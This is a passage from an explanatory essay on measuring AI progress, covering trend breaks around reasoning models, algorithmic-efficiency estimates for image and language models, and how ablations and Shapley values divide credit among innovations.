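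Two lines usually fit a set of points better than one, so a better fit alone proves little. In April 2026 Epoch AI therefore tested how well eight kinds of curve, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity, predicted data they had not been fitted to. The researchers fitted each curve to the early models, measured its error over the following six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. They then left out parts of the data to see whether the curves' ranking changed.

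They did this for four measures. Three showed strong evidence of a speed-up:

- the capabilities index;
- an index of mathematics benchmarks;
- the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

Across these three measures, the best fit was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. On each measure alone, however, some smoothly accelerating curves fit about as well, so progress may have sped up gradually rather than suddenly at a particular date.

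The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. In this test, models get five attempts to write working code for a machine learning problem, without outside tools. Developers had not focused on such conditions. The test also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a speed-up might have gone undetected. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best.

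An earlier test by Epoch AI seems to be evidence against reasoning models as the cause of the speedup. Epoch looked at models from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that growth in the index rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year. Its best estimate for the date of the change was 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model was released. The 90 percent interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024, so it also ended before that release.

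The method may explain the early date. The researchers required the two lines to meet at the break, so their fit could not include a sudden jump. In the September 2026 figures, the line for reasoning models begins about 4.7 points above the other, and the two lines cross around February 2024 if extended backwards. A jump in September 2024 could therefore look like a bend that spring. There is reasonable evidence that reasoning models caused the change, but the dates alone cannot establish it.

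### What reasoning models were worth

The index measures points rather than savings in compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which was probably built on it. The researchers fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then read off the compute that corresponded to o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gain was equivalent to using about 9 times as much pretraining compute. Estimates from other benchmarks and pairs of models ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x. By comparison, reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the cost of training.

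A 10x gain equals about two years of algorithmic progress at 3.0x a year. Epoch AI considers it plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks. This gain is the best recent evidence that one change can outweigh many refinements.

Part of the gain, however, comes from using more compute when the model answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so the researchers could separate the effect of longer thinking from that of reasoning training. They credited roughly half the gain to each. On a logarithmic scale, half of a 10x gain is a little over 3x. With extended thinking, the model produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which users pay for each time, whereas adopting a better optimizer adds no such expense.

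The estimate also depends on few data points and on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built from. It leaves out other improvements in pretraining, which could make the true gain larger. The gain also varies with the task. One version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models did little better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Still, only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

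### New paradigm or extension

Reasoning training can be seen as an extension of the existing method. Reasoning models are still Transformers and still begin with ordinary pretraining, and developers had already used reinforcement learning to make chatbots follow human preferences. By Dotan and Milli's classification, the model type has not changed, and Alexander does not think the 2024 change was the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind.

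The argument for calling reasoning training a new paradigm is that it gives developers two more ways to turn compute into performance. They can use compute to reward a model for reaching correct answers through its own steps, whereas pretraining rewards it for predicting other people's text. They can also let the finished model think for longer to improve an answer. This fits Xu's idea of a method with a wider range, and it explains how the trend could become steeper instead of jumping only once.

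Epoch AI lists three changes that developers made within the same few months: they used more compute for answering, relied more on reinforcement learning after pretraining, and had models write out their reasoning. The simple rule behind the figures of 6 and 14 points cannot separate the effects of these changes. It also counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line includes whatever later models gained from larger budgets, better data and small refinements. Byrnes reports that some researchers say other kinds of training produce reasoning just as well. The rise to 14 points a year therefore came from several changes. Reasoning training was probably the most important, but nobody has measured its share.

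### How rare large jumps are

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measures each one by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled. A 2007 jump in computer chess, for example, was worth a little over five years. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare on measures that people care about. The researchers had verified about five such jumps when they wrote the page, and their longer investigation later found more. They exclude the first appearance of a technology, because going from nothing to something would always count as infinite progress.

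By this standard, reasoning models were not a large discontinuity. The jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. The faster progress that followed mattered more, adding almost eight points in a year beyond the old trend. The rarity of jumps is therefore weak evidence against the importance of large changes in method, because most of a new method's effect can come from faster progress after the jump.

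Some people expect a discontinuity in AI progress because intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm that somebody could find in a single step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet discontinuities have been rare. People who expect one in AI would need a reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions.

### When the next large change might come

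Critics of language models such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think that AGI will require a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander estimates how much this would delay AGI using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again.

To turn this into probabilities, suppose that the last large change came *a* years ago and that today is an arbitrary moment in the gap between it and the next one. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait will exceed *t* years only if that fraction is below a/(a + t), so

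P(wait longer than t) = a/(a + t)

The chance falls to one half when *t* equals *a*, so the median wait is *a*. It falls to three quarters when *t* equals *a*/3, so there is a 25 percent chance that the change comes by then. The Transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so the median wait for another change that large is nine years, with a 25 percent chance that it comes within three. For a change as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is sixteen years, with a 25 percent chance within a little over five. Alexander argues that even someone who thinks AGI needs another such change should therefore take seriously the chance that it comes by the early 2030s.

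The formula uses only one fact, the date of the last event that counts. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes multi-layer networks in 1967, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. Each gives a different answer:

| Last change that counts | Years before 2026 | 25 percent chance within | Median wait | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
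| Human feedback and chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

Some of this spread is harmless, because larger changes should take longer to arrive. But it is hard to decide which events are the same size. If reasoning was worth 10x and the Transformer about 7x, the last change as large as the Transformer came two years ago, and the 25 percent point falls from three years to eight months. If reasoning was only an extension, the 25 percent point stays at three years. The calculation cannot help settle the dispute over what counts as a large change, because its result depends on the answer.

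It also leaves out the earlier gaps. Alexander lists four landmarks from the 1950s to the Transformer in 2017, about twenty years apart on average. If such changes arrive at random at that constant rate, the chance of another within about six years is 25 percent, and the median wait is about fourteen years. Alexander expects a shorter wait than Lindy's law suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI systems will increasingly do research.

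He also doubts that a new paradigm would cause a break in the trend. In his view, new paradigms have let scaling continue once an old one could no longer turn more compute into better results. As long as language models keep improving with scale, companies have little reason to risk a replacement. If progress stalled, they would try existing alternatives, and with one that worked, progress would resume from the same point at about the same rate. Reasoning models do not fit this pattern well, since they arrived while the older models were still improving and made the trend steeper.

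## What aggregate studies have found, and what they cannot show

Both sides of the dispute rely on overall rates of progress, such as the 3.0x a year that exceeded Cotra's forecast. Researchers estimate these rates from large collections of models, usually without asking which innovations were responsible. They use two main methods. One tracks how the minimum compute needed to reach a fixed score changes over the years. The other fits a scaling law to many models and adds terms for the year, so that the law can predict better performance for newer models with the same size and amount of data.

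### The least compute for a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the first method on image classification. Their target was AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of the images. They trained later networks from published code and counted the epochs, or passes through the training images, that each one needed to match AlexNet. They calculated the training compute by multiplying the epochs by the number of images and the operations per image. They then picked out the networks that had set a new record for low compute. The last record, set in 2019, gives the 44-fold saving and the 16-month halving time mentioned earlier.

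Their list of record-setters allows a rough check on how uneven the steps were:

| Network | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over the previous record | Log share of the 44x |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3x | 4.3x | 39% |
| MobileNet | 11x | 2.6x | 25% |
| ShuffleNet, version 1 | 21x | 1.9x | 17% |
| ShuffleNet, version 2 | 25x | 1.2x | 5% |
| EfficientNet | 44x | 1.8x | 15% |

The largest step accounts for about two fifths of the log gain, and the next two together account for about as much. Progress was therefore less even than a steady stream of refinements would produce, but no single network accounts for most of the gain. The table also compares whole networks, each of which combined several innovations. Hernandez and Brown tentatively credit five: sparsity (leaving out many of the connections between units), batch normalisation (rescaling the values inside the network during training),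 skip connections, automated search for good designs, and choosing the right size of network for the target.

Multiplying the separate gains does not give the total gain. Batch normalisation saved 14x in its inventors' own experiment, and GoogLeNet saved 4.3x. Those two figures multiply to about 60x, which is more than the total.

Choices that had little to do with progress also affected the result. When Hernandez and Brown made the learning-rate schedule smoother, the measured efficiency of many networks rose by a factor of 2 to 4, although their final accuracy hardly changed. AlexNet reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its training had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30x instead of 44x.

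The choice of target matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated the halving time for different scores, this time counting only a network's first guess. The compute needed for 60 percent accuracy, close to AlexNet's level, halved every 7.7 months. For 84 percent it halved every 5.4 months, and for 88 percent every 20 days. In computer chess, too, software looks more important at higher levels of play.

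The method also measures progress only after some system first reaches the target, so the 44x figure excludes AlexNet's own advance over earlier image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown suspect that such advances account for most progress. They guess that scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play video games, to AlphaGo's level at Go could easily have taken 1,000 or more times as much compute as AlphaGo used. People like Yudkowsky consider these advances the most important, so a low or smooth rate under this method is weak evidence against their view.

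### A scaling law with terms for the year

The second method uses every model whose size, data and score are known, whether or not it set a record. Erdil and Besiroglu applied it to ImageNet and found that every nine months, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given score, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They attributed 25 to 70 percent of the improvement between pairs of well-known models to algorithms.

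Ho and colleagues brought the method to language models. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, and could use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. All had results on one of three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. Their equation adds two terms for time to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

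As before, L is the loss, E is its irreducible part, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and α and β set how quickly the errors shrink as N and D grow. The new terms are the model's date Y, a reference year Y₀, and α_year and β_year, which set how quickly the same errors shrink over time when N and D stay fixed.

In their preferred version, Ho and colleagues set E to zero because they could not estimate it well from their data, and they fitted A and B separately for each collection of text. They reported that including E made no practical difference to the rate.

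The halving time comes from asking how much extra data would have the same effect as waiting. Waiting T years multiplies the data error by e^(−β_year·T). Multiplying D by e^((β_year/β)·T) does exactly the same. Progress is therefore worth a doubling of the data when (β_year/β)·T equals ln 2, or about 0.693, and the halving time for data is

T_D = (β/β_year) · ln 2

The same reasoning gives T_N = (α/α_year) · ln 2 for parameters. Because compute is roughly 6ND, the two growth rates add:

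1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

Ho and colleagues' central estimates were β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036, which make T_D about 9.2 months. For parameters they found α = 0.068 and α_year = 0.004, which make T_N almost twelve years. Together these give a halving time for compute of 8.7 months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The median is equivalent to a gain of 2.7x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x.

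On these figures, almost all of the progress came from needing less data. The split between data and parameters is much less certain than the total. Neither α_year nor β_year differs significantly from zero, and in the resampled fits one tends to rise when the other falls. A co-author, writing for Epoch AI, adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters. He also gives a wider interval for the total, 1.5x to 64x a year, recalculated with updated data.

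The result does not depend on one form of the equation. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 specifications, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months. They also compared models directly, looking for later ones that matched GPT-2, Gopher and the 2019 model Megatron-LM with less compute, and found halving times of 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months respectively.

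At the fitted rate, the total gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000x. Compute budgets grew about a millionfold over the same period. Using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added, Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. They caution that no pair of models in their collection shows a gain of 22,000x, or even 10,000x. The figure is calculated from the trend, and nobody has trained a tiny modern model that matches a 2014 model trained with 22,000 times as much compute.

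### What Ho and colleagues credit to the Transformer

The same study contains the most widely used estimate of the Transformer's value, which is easy to misquote because the paper includes several figures. Ho and colleagues' equation allowed Transformers a lower loss than other networks of the same size, data and date, and the fitted difference was 4.6 percent. Because loss falls very slowly in that equation as compute grows, even this small difference is equivalent to a large increase in compute. They estimated the increase at 7.2x (95 percent interval 3.3x to 45.7x) at 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs of the time, and at 6.6x at 10^22 FLOP.

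The 20 percent log share given earlier uses the central estimate. With a total gain of 20,000x, the ends of the interval give shares of 12 and 39 percent. The data are therefore compatible with the Transformer being one of many useful innovations, at the low end, or supplying almost two fifths of nine years' progress, at the high end.

The paper also cites a much larger gain, 61x, from Hernandez and Brown, who compared the Transformer with a 2014 recurrent network on a single test of English-to-French translation. That figure includes whatever else researchers had learned in the three years between the two systems. Against GNMT, a recurrent system published only a year before the Transformer, the gain was 9x, close to the 7.2x. The 7.2x estimate may also be too low, because Ho and colleagues did not control for passage length, and Transformers have a greater advantage on long passages.

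Epoch AI also estimates that Chinchilla scaling, the corrected balance between model size and data, was worth 8 to 16 months of progress. Adding the Transformer's nearly two years gives about two and a half to three years out of nine. On the central estimates, the two innovations account for roughly a third of the total log gain. Small refinements could account for the rest, but the rest also includes better data and everything else that changed with time.

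To estimate how fast progress was without the Transformer, Ho and colleagues refitted their equation to the other networks alone. The central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, almost the same as for the full set. But with half the data removed, the interval ran from minus 30.6 to 34.8 months, so the result does not rule out that algorithms had become worse.

### Newer and faster estimates

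The language tests in that study are of little use for recent chatbots, which developers judge by their answers to questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore relates its combined capability score, based on 38 benchmarks, to training compute:

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

Here k is the improvement from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models, because Meta trained the members of each family in the same way at different sizes. They calculated b for every model and measured how fast it rose among the most capable ones. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

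The researchers estimated k from only twelve models, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is very sensitive to it. Using only the second Llama family gives 4x a year, while using only the third, Llama 3.1, gives 20x. If extra compute seems to help less, more of the improvement must come from algorithms. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1x to 50x. The researchers also assumed that k stays the same over time and at every scale.

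In December 2025, Scher estimated even faster progress. He returned to the fixed-score method, using models released between 2023 and 2025 and an index of ten benchmarks. At each of about a dozen score levels, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell by 16x a year on the median line, and by nearly 60x on a weighted average. On one line it fell by 30,000x a year. Epoch AI warns in its review of the literature that such lines are often based on a handful of models. An extreme case is a line from Grok 4 to GPT-5, which appeared about a month later and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a full year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million.

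One critic objected that Scher's result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The critic argued that their developers had made up for weak methods with huge amounts of compute, so the next models to reach the same scores looked unusually efficient. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other doubts remain, because later developers may have trained more directly for the benchmarks, or the questions may have leaked into their training data. Reasoning models also save training compute partly by using more when they answer.

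What Scher measured, which he calls catch-up, is also narrower than progress at the frontier. It concerns how little compute a developer needs to match what somebody has already achieved. The follower can train a small model on the output of the larger one and knows in advance that the goal is possible. Scher and his critic expected similar rates of catch-up. Asked how much compute would match a September 2025 DeepSeek model one year later, Scher predicted a twentieth of the original amount and the critic about a thirteenth.

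Converted to gains per year, the main estimates are:

| Study | Models | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, from 2012 | 2.5x | 1.4x–8x |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Recent language models | 6x | 1x–50x |
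| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16x | 2x–200x, around his overall guess of 20x |

Progress may have sped up, but the rising figures are poor evidence of it. The later studies use harder tests, which tend to produce faster rates, and they include some of the gains from training after pretraining. The Epoch AI writer's best guess for all stages of training is 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x.

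### Differences between developers

Ho and colleagues' equation treats the quality of algorithms as depending only on the date, which implies that every company and university had equally good methods on any given day. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how the estimated rate of progress is biased if some had better methods than others.

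If the developers with the most money also have the best methods, their models do well for both reasons. But the equation contains only the size of the model and the data, so the gains from better methods are counted as gains from scale. The fitted β is then too large, and since the rate of progress is β_year divided by β, the estimated rate is too low. The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A company with better methods may lead the market with a modest training run, while a weaker rival spends more to keep up. Better methods are then associated with less data, so β is too small and the estimated rate is too high.

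Whitfill tested the size of the effect in a simulation that used the real dates and data sizes from the study. He set the true rate at 45 percent a year. The estimate was 16.5 percent when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93 percent with the opposite correlation. He warns that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

A comparison with experiments suggests that the published rate is too high. When researchers train models of different sizes with the same algorithm, differences in methods cannot distort β. A reanalysis of the experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues puts β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues fitted 0.04. Whitfill calculates, as a first pass, that Ho and colleagues overstated progress about ninefold, or sevenfold using Hoffmann and colleagues' original β of 0.28. A ninefold slower growth rate would lengthen the halving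 time from 8.4 months to more than six years. Larger exponents would also shrink the Transformer's estimated gain, because the small fitted ones turn a 4.6 percent lower loss into a saving of 7.2x.

There are reasons to doubt a correction that large. Ho and colleagues had noticed the mismatch and explained it differently. Most of their models fall in a range of compute where the two best-known scaling laws have similar slopes, so the data cannot determine the exponents precisely. Whitfill agrees that the results could differ for many reasons. Direct comparisons also suggest faster progress. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model from OpenAI, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 and did far better on a broad test of knowledge, which works out to progress of 2x to 5x a year. The Epoch AI writer nonetheless calls the argument for the correction "potentially quite a devastating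 rebuttal" of his own paper.

A later study measured the differences between developers directly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, to four things:

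- its training compute;
- progress shared by the whole field, measured by which of three periods it appeared in;
- the company that made it, whose lasting advantage they call its "secret sauce";
- everything else particular to that model.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the differences in performance and model-specific factors explained 47 percent, which leaves about a fifth for shared progress and company effects together. For the 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained 45 percent and model-specific factors 36 percent. When Mertens and colleagues also analysed large and small models separately, the share explained by company effects ranged from 14 to 34 percent and the share explained by shared progress from 3 to 10 percent.

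Algorithms made respectable gains, even though common progress explains only a small share of the differences between models in the sample. Mertens and colleagues estimate that common progress cut the compute needed for a given score by 7.5x over the two and a half years in which the models appeared. But the amount of compute used varied by more than 1,000x across the sample, so it explains far more of the variation.

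Compute matters even more among the best models, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to it. They compared the top models of the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute. It scored 2.5 points higher on their scale, which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Compute contributed 2.9 points, shared progress 0.7 and the change of company 0.3, while factors particular to the model subtracted 1.3. Algorithms played a bigger role below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell fiftyfold.

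The differences in efficiency are far too large for the date alone to explain. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute and Microsoft 60 times as much. Even after allowing for company and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues also found that developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, though the relationship was not statistically significant. Such a relationship would mean that Whitfill's bias makes published rates too high.

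### Progress as a residual

Economists measure productivity growth as the growth in output that more labour and capital cannot explain. This remainder includes new technology, but also better management, better-educated workers and errors in the statistics. Aggregate studies of AI treat algorithmic progress similarly, as whatever improvement remains after accounting for compute and the amount of data.

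Many things besides algorithms end up in that remainder. Ho and colleagues say that they cannot separate better training data from better use of the same data. They also estimate that models' growing ability to take longer passages into account lowered the loss each year by 10 to 60 percent as much as all algorithmic progress did. This could count as an algorithmic advance or as a change in the test conditions. A company's "secret sauce" likewise includes its data, its engineers and any larger models it can use as teachers.

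Errors in the inputs have the same effect. For large commercial models, Mertens and colleagues had to rely on an outside website's estimates of size and data. In their fit, ten times as much compute adds 0.79 points. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the compute they assumed, the contribution of scale would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 points, and the penalty for factors particular to the model would shrink from 1.3 to 0.5. The model would seem far better designed only because the compute estimate had changed. Their main conclusion about scale held when they left out the models with such estimates, but the figure for any one model can still be badly wrong.

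### Why a steady rate fits either history

A remainder of this kind does not separate refinements from paradigm changes. Most of these studies also assume a constant rate of progress, so they cannot use timing to tell the two apart. Erdil and Besiroglu say they made this assumption because they had too few models from each year to estimate a separate rate for each year, and that their result does not show that progress was constant.

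Progress that looks steady may still include one large innovation. Suppose the compute needed for some result falls 64-fold in six years. In one history, dozens of small refinements halve it every year. In another, refinements reduce it only 1.41-fold a year, and a single innovation reduces it 8-fold at the end of the third year. That innovation accounts for half of the total log gain, yet the two histories begin and end at the same points and never differ by more than 2.8-fold in between. Models from the same companies and period can differ 41-fold in efficiency, so telling the two histories apart would take a great many comparable models from each year.

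Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced difference only for 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, with faster progress afterwards. The differences for the other years were slight. They do not consider the result strong evidence of a speed-up, because they had too little data to detect moderate changes. The test could also miss a large innovation that brought one jump, after which progress returned to its old pace, because it is designed to detect a lasting change in the rate.

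It is also unclear whether the gains were constant multipliers. When Ho and colleagues let the exponents α and β change over time, the equation predicted the held-out models almost as well as before. If the exponents did change, some innovations save more compute in larger training runs, so a few old ideas could look like steady progress.

Mertens and colleagues estimated progress separately for each of their three periods instead of assuming a constant rate, and their results show a step. Shared progress was equivalent to about a 7.8x increase in compute by the second period, which began in late 2023, and 7.5x by the third. All of the measured gain therefore came early, with none between mid-2024 and early 2025, although the margins of error are wide enough to hide a moderate gain in the third period. Among the major developers alone, the gain by the third period was only about 2.2x and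 not statistically distinguishable from no gain. Even if the step is real, these estimates cannot identify its cause, since many developers could have adopted several refinements, or similar data, at about the same time.

Whitfill suggests experiments in which researchers randomly assign the algorithm or the amount of compute, so that better methods are not systematically paired with more compute. Ho and colleagues also consider experiments the better way to measure what a particular innovation contributed.

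## How the contribution of one innovation is measured

Researchers usually measure what one innovation contributed with an ablation. They remove or revert one component of a working system and measure how much more compute the altered system needs to match the original's performance. The result depends on what else is in the system and on how carefully the researchers tuned both versions.

### An ablation from start to finish

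The researchers begin with a baseline, which consists of a network design, a collection of text and a set of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). They change one component and keep the rest the same. Then they retune the hyperparameters, because the new component may work best with different ones. They train both versions with several amounts of compute and fit a curve to the baseline's results. From the curve, they estimate how much compute the baseline would need to match the changed version. They divide this by the compute that the changed version used to get the compute-equivalent gain.

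Suppose a baseline network reaches a loss of 3.50 after 2 billion tokens of text, 3.34 after 4 billion and 3.21 after 8 billion. These results fit the curve

L = 2.5 + (D/2)^(−0.25)

where D is the number of tokens in billions. With a new component, a network of the same size reaches 3.29 after 4 billion tokens. Setting L to 3.29 gives D = 5.1, so the baseline would need 5.1 billion tokens to do as well. For networks of equal size, compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so the gain is 5.1/4, or about 1.28x. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, use a curve of this form to compare optimizers.

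Small errors in the loss cause large errors in the gain. If better tuning had brought the baseline to 3.32 after 4 billion tokens and improved the rest of its curve in proportion, the gain would be only 1.16x. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate that a 2 percent change in loss can mean a 40 percent change in estimated compute.

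Each budget also needs its own complete training run. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the rate falls. A comparison halfway through a run can therefore rank the optimizers wrongly.

### What single components are worth

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which they trained on 20 tokens of web text per parameter. They tried at least three learning rates for each version. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

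| Change | Gain in training compute |
|---|---|
| Activation function: GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| Encoding of word order: sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44x |
| Normalisation after each operation to normalisation before it | 1.87x |
| Type of normalisation: LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09x |
| Learning-rate schedule: best against worst of three common ones | Under 1.05x |
| Optimizer: SGD to AdamW | 1.67x |
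| Optimizer: Adam to AdamW | Negligible |

Normalisation rescales the values inside the network. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the oldest and simplest optimizer, while AdamW adapts the size of the update for each parameter separately.

None of the changes reaches a 2x gain, which fits the idea that progress comes from many small refinements. But the gains are uneven. If they are simply multiplied together, three changes account for more than four fifths of the total log gain: the position of the normalisation, the optimizer and the encoding of word order.

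The experiments were very small. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, so these models' predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely tokens. Other researchers' estimates for rotary encodings range from 10 to 70 percent, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the figure to depend on the length of the passages, which was only 128 tokens in their experiments. However, in separate experiments, they found that these refinements were worth about the same at every model size they tested.

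### Why the separate gains do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues also reverted four components together: the activation function, the normalisation, the encoding of word order and the schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55x, but the joint gain was only 1.33x. When they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, multiplying the gains from all the steps predicted 21.7x, but they measured 7.9x. The step from the LSTM to the older Transformer is worth about 6x in both calculations, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the four refinements.

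They explain this by comparing the network to a car. A modern car with the engine of a Ford Model T might perform far worse than the original Model T did, because the old engine does not suit the new parts. Someone who tested each old part this way would overestimate each new part's contribution. Likewise, removing modern normalisation from a network designed around it may reduce performance by more than adding it to an older network improved performance.

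The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues got the joint gain of 1.33x from curves fitted to models of many sizes, but individual training runs showed a joint gain of 2.7x, much closer to the predicted 3.55x. The choice affects the wider dispute because their estimate that refinements supplied 12 percent of the log gain between 2012 and 2023 relies on the smaller figure. With 2.7x, the share would be about 19 percent.

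### Dividing a joint gain

When gains interact, researchers have to choose how to divide the credit. Suppose innovation A alone gives a gain of 4x, innovation B alone gives nothing, and the two together give 8x. There are several reasonable ways to measure what each contributed:

| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each one to the old system | 4x | 1x | 4x |
| Remove each one from the finished system | 8x | 2x | 16x |
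| Follow history, if A came first | 4x | 2x | 8x |
| Follow history, if B came first | 8x | 1x | 8x |
| Shapley value | 5.7x | 1.4x | 8x |

If innovation A alone gives a 2x gain, B alone gives none, and the two together give 4x, then adding each to the old system gives them too little credit in total, because B's benefit appears only when A is present. Removing each from the finished system gives them too much credit. Removing A loses the whole 4x gain and removing B loses a factor of 2x, so the 2x that depends on both is counted twice.

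This helps to interpret the ablations of Gundlach and colleagues, who removed parts from a finished system. The losses from removing parts separately multiplied to more than the loss from removing them together, as they do here, which suggests that the parts work better together. If the parts had been redundant, the product would have been smaller than the joint loss. Removing either of two interchangeable parts does not reduce performance, so an ablation would measure a gain of 1x for each, even if the system depended heavily on having one of them.

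Following history gives credits that multiply to the right total, but they depend on who published first. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of cooperation, removes this dependence by averaging over every possible order. In base-2 logarithms, a gain of 4x is 2 and a gain of 8x is 3. The calculation for the example is then:

- If A comes first, it contributes 2 and B contributes 3 − 2 = 1.
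- If B comes first, it contributes 0 and A contributes 3 − 0 = 3.
- A's average is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5, which is a gain of 2^2.5, or about 5.7x.
- B's average is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, which is a gain of 2^0.5, or about 1.4x.

The two credits multiply to 8x, and A's log share is 2.5/3, or 83 percent.

An exact calculation with this method needs a result for every combination of innovations, each with its own tuning, so the computation required grows quickly with the number of innovations. Four innovations have 16 combinations, while the 77 records in a contest described below would have more than 10^23. Researchers could average over a random sample of the orders in which innovations can be added, but even that would take many training runs.

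A Shapley value also depends on how finely someone divides the innovations. Suppose A consists of two ideas, neither of which works without the other. Counting them separately gives three innovations, which can be added in six orders, and B contributes its 1 only in the two orders where it comes last. Its average falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and its log share from 17 to 11 percent, although neither B nor the final system has changed. The Transformer has this problem, because one person might count it as a single invention and another as several.

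Another open question is whether an enabling idea deserves credit for the gains from later ideas that build on it. In the example, B doubles efficiency only once A exists. Someone who thinks B's inventors earned that doubling would credit A with 4x, while someone who thinks A made it possible would credit A with 8x. The Shapley value gives A a figure between the two because it treats both orders as equally likely. In practice, one order may be impossible, as with improvements to the Transformer's normalisation, which nobody could have made before the Transformer existed.

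### The tuning problem

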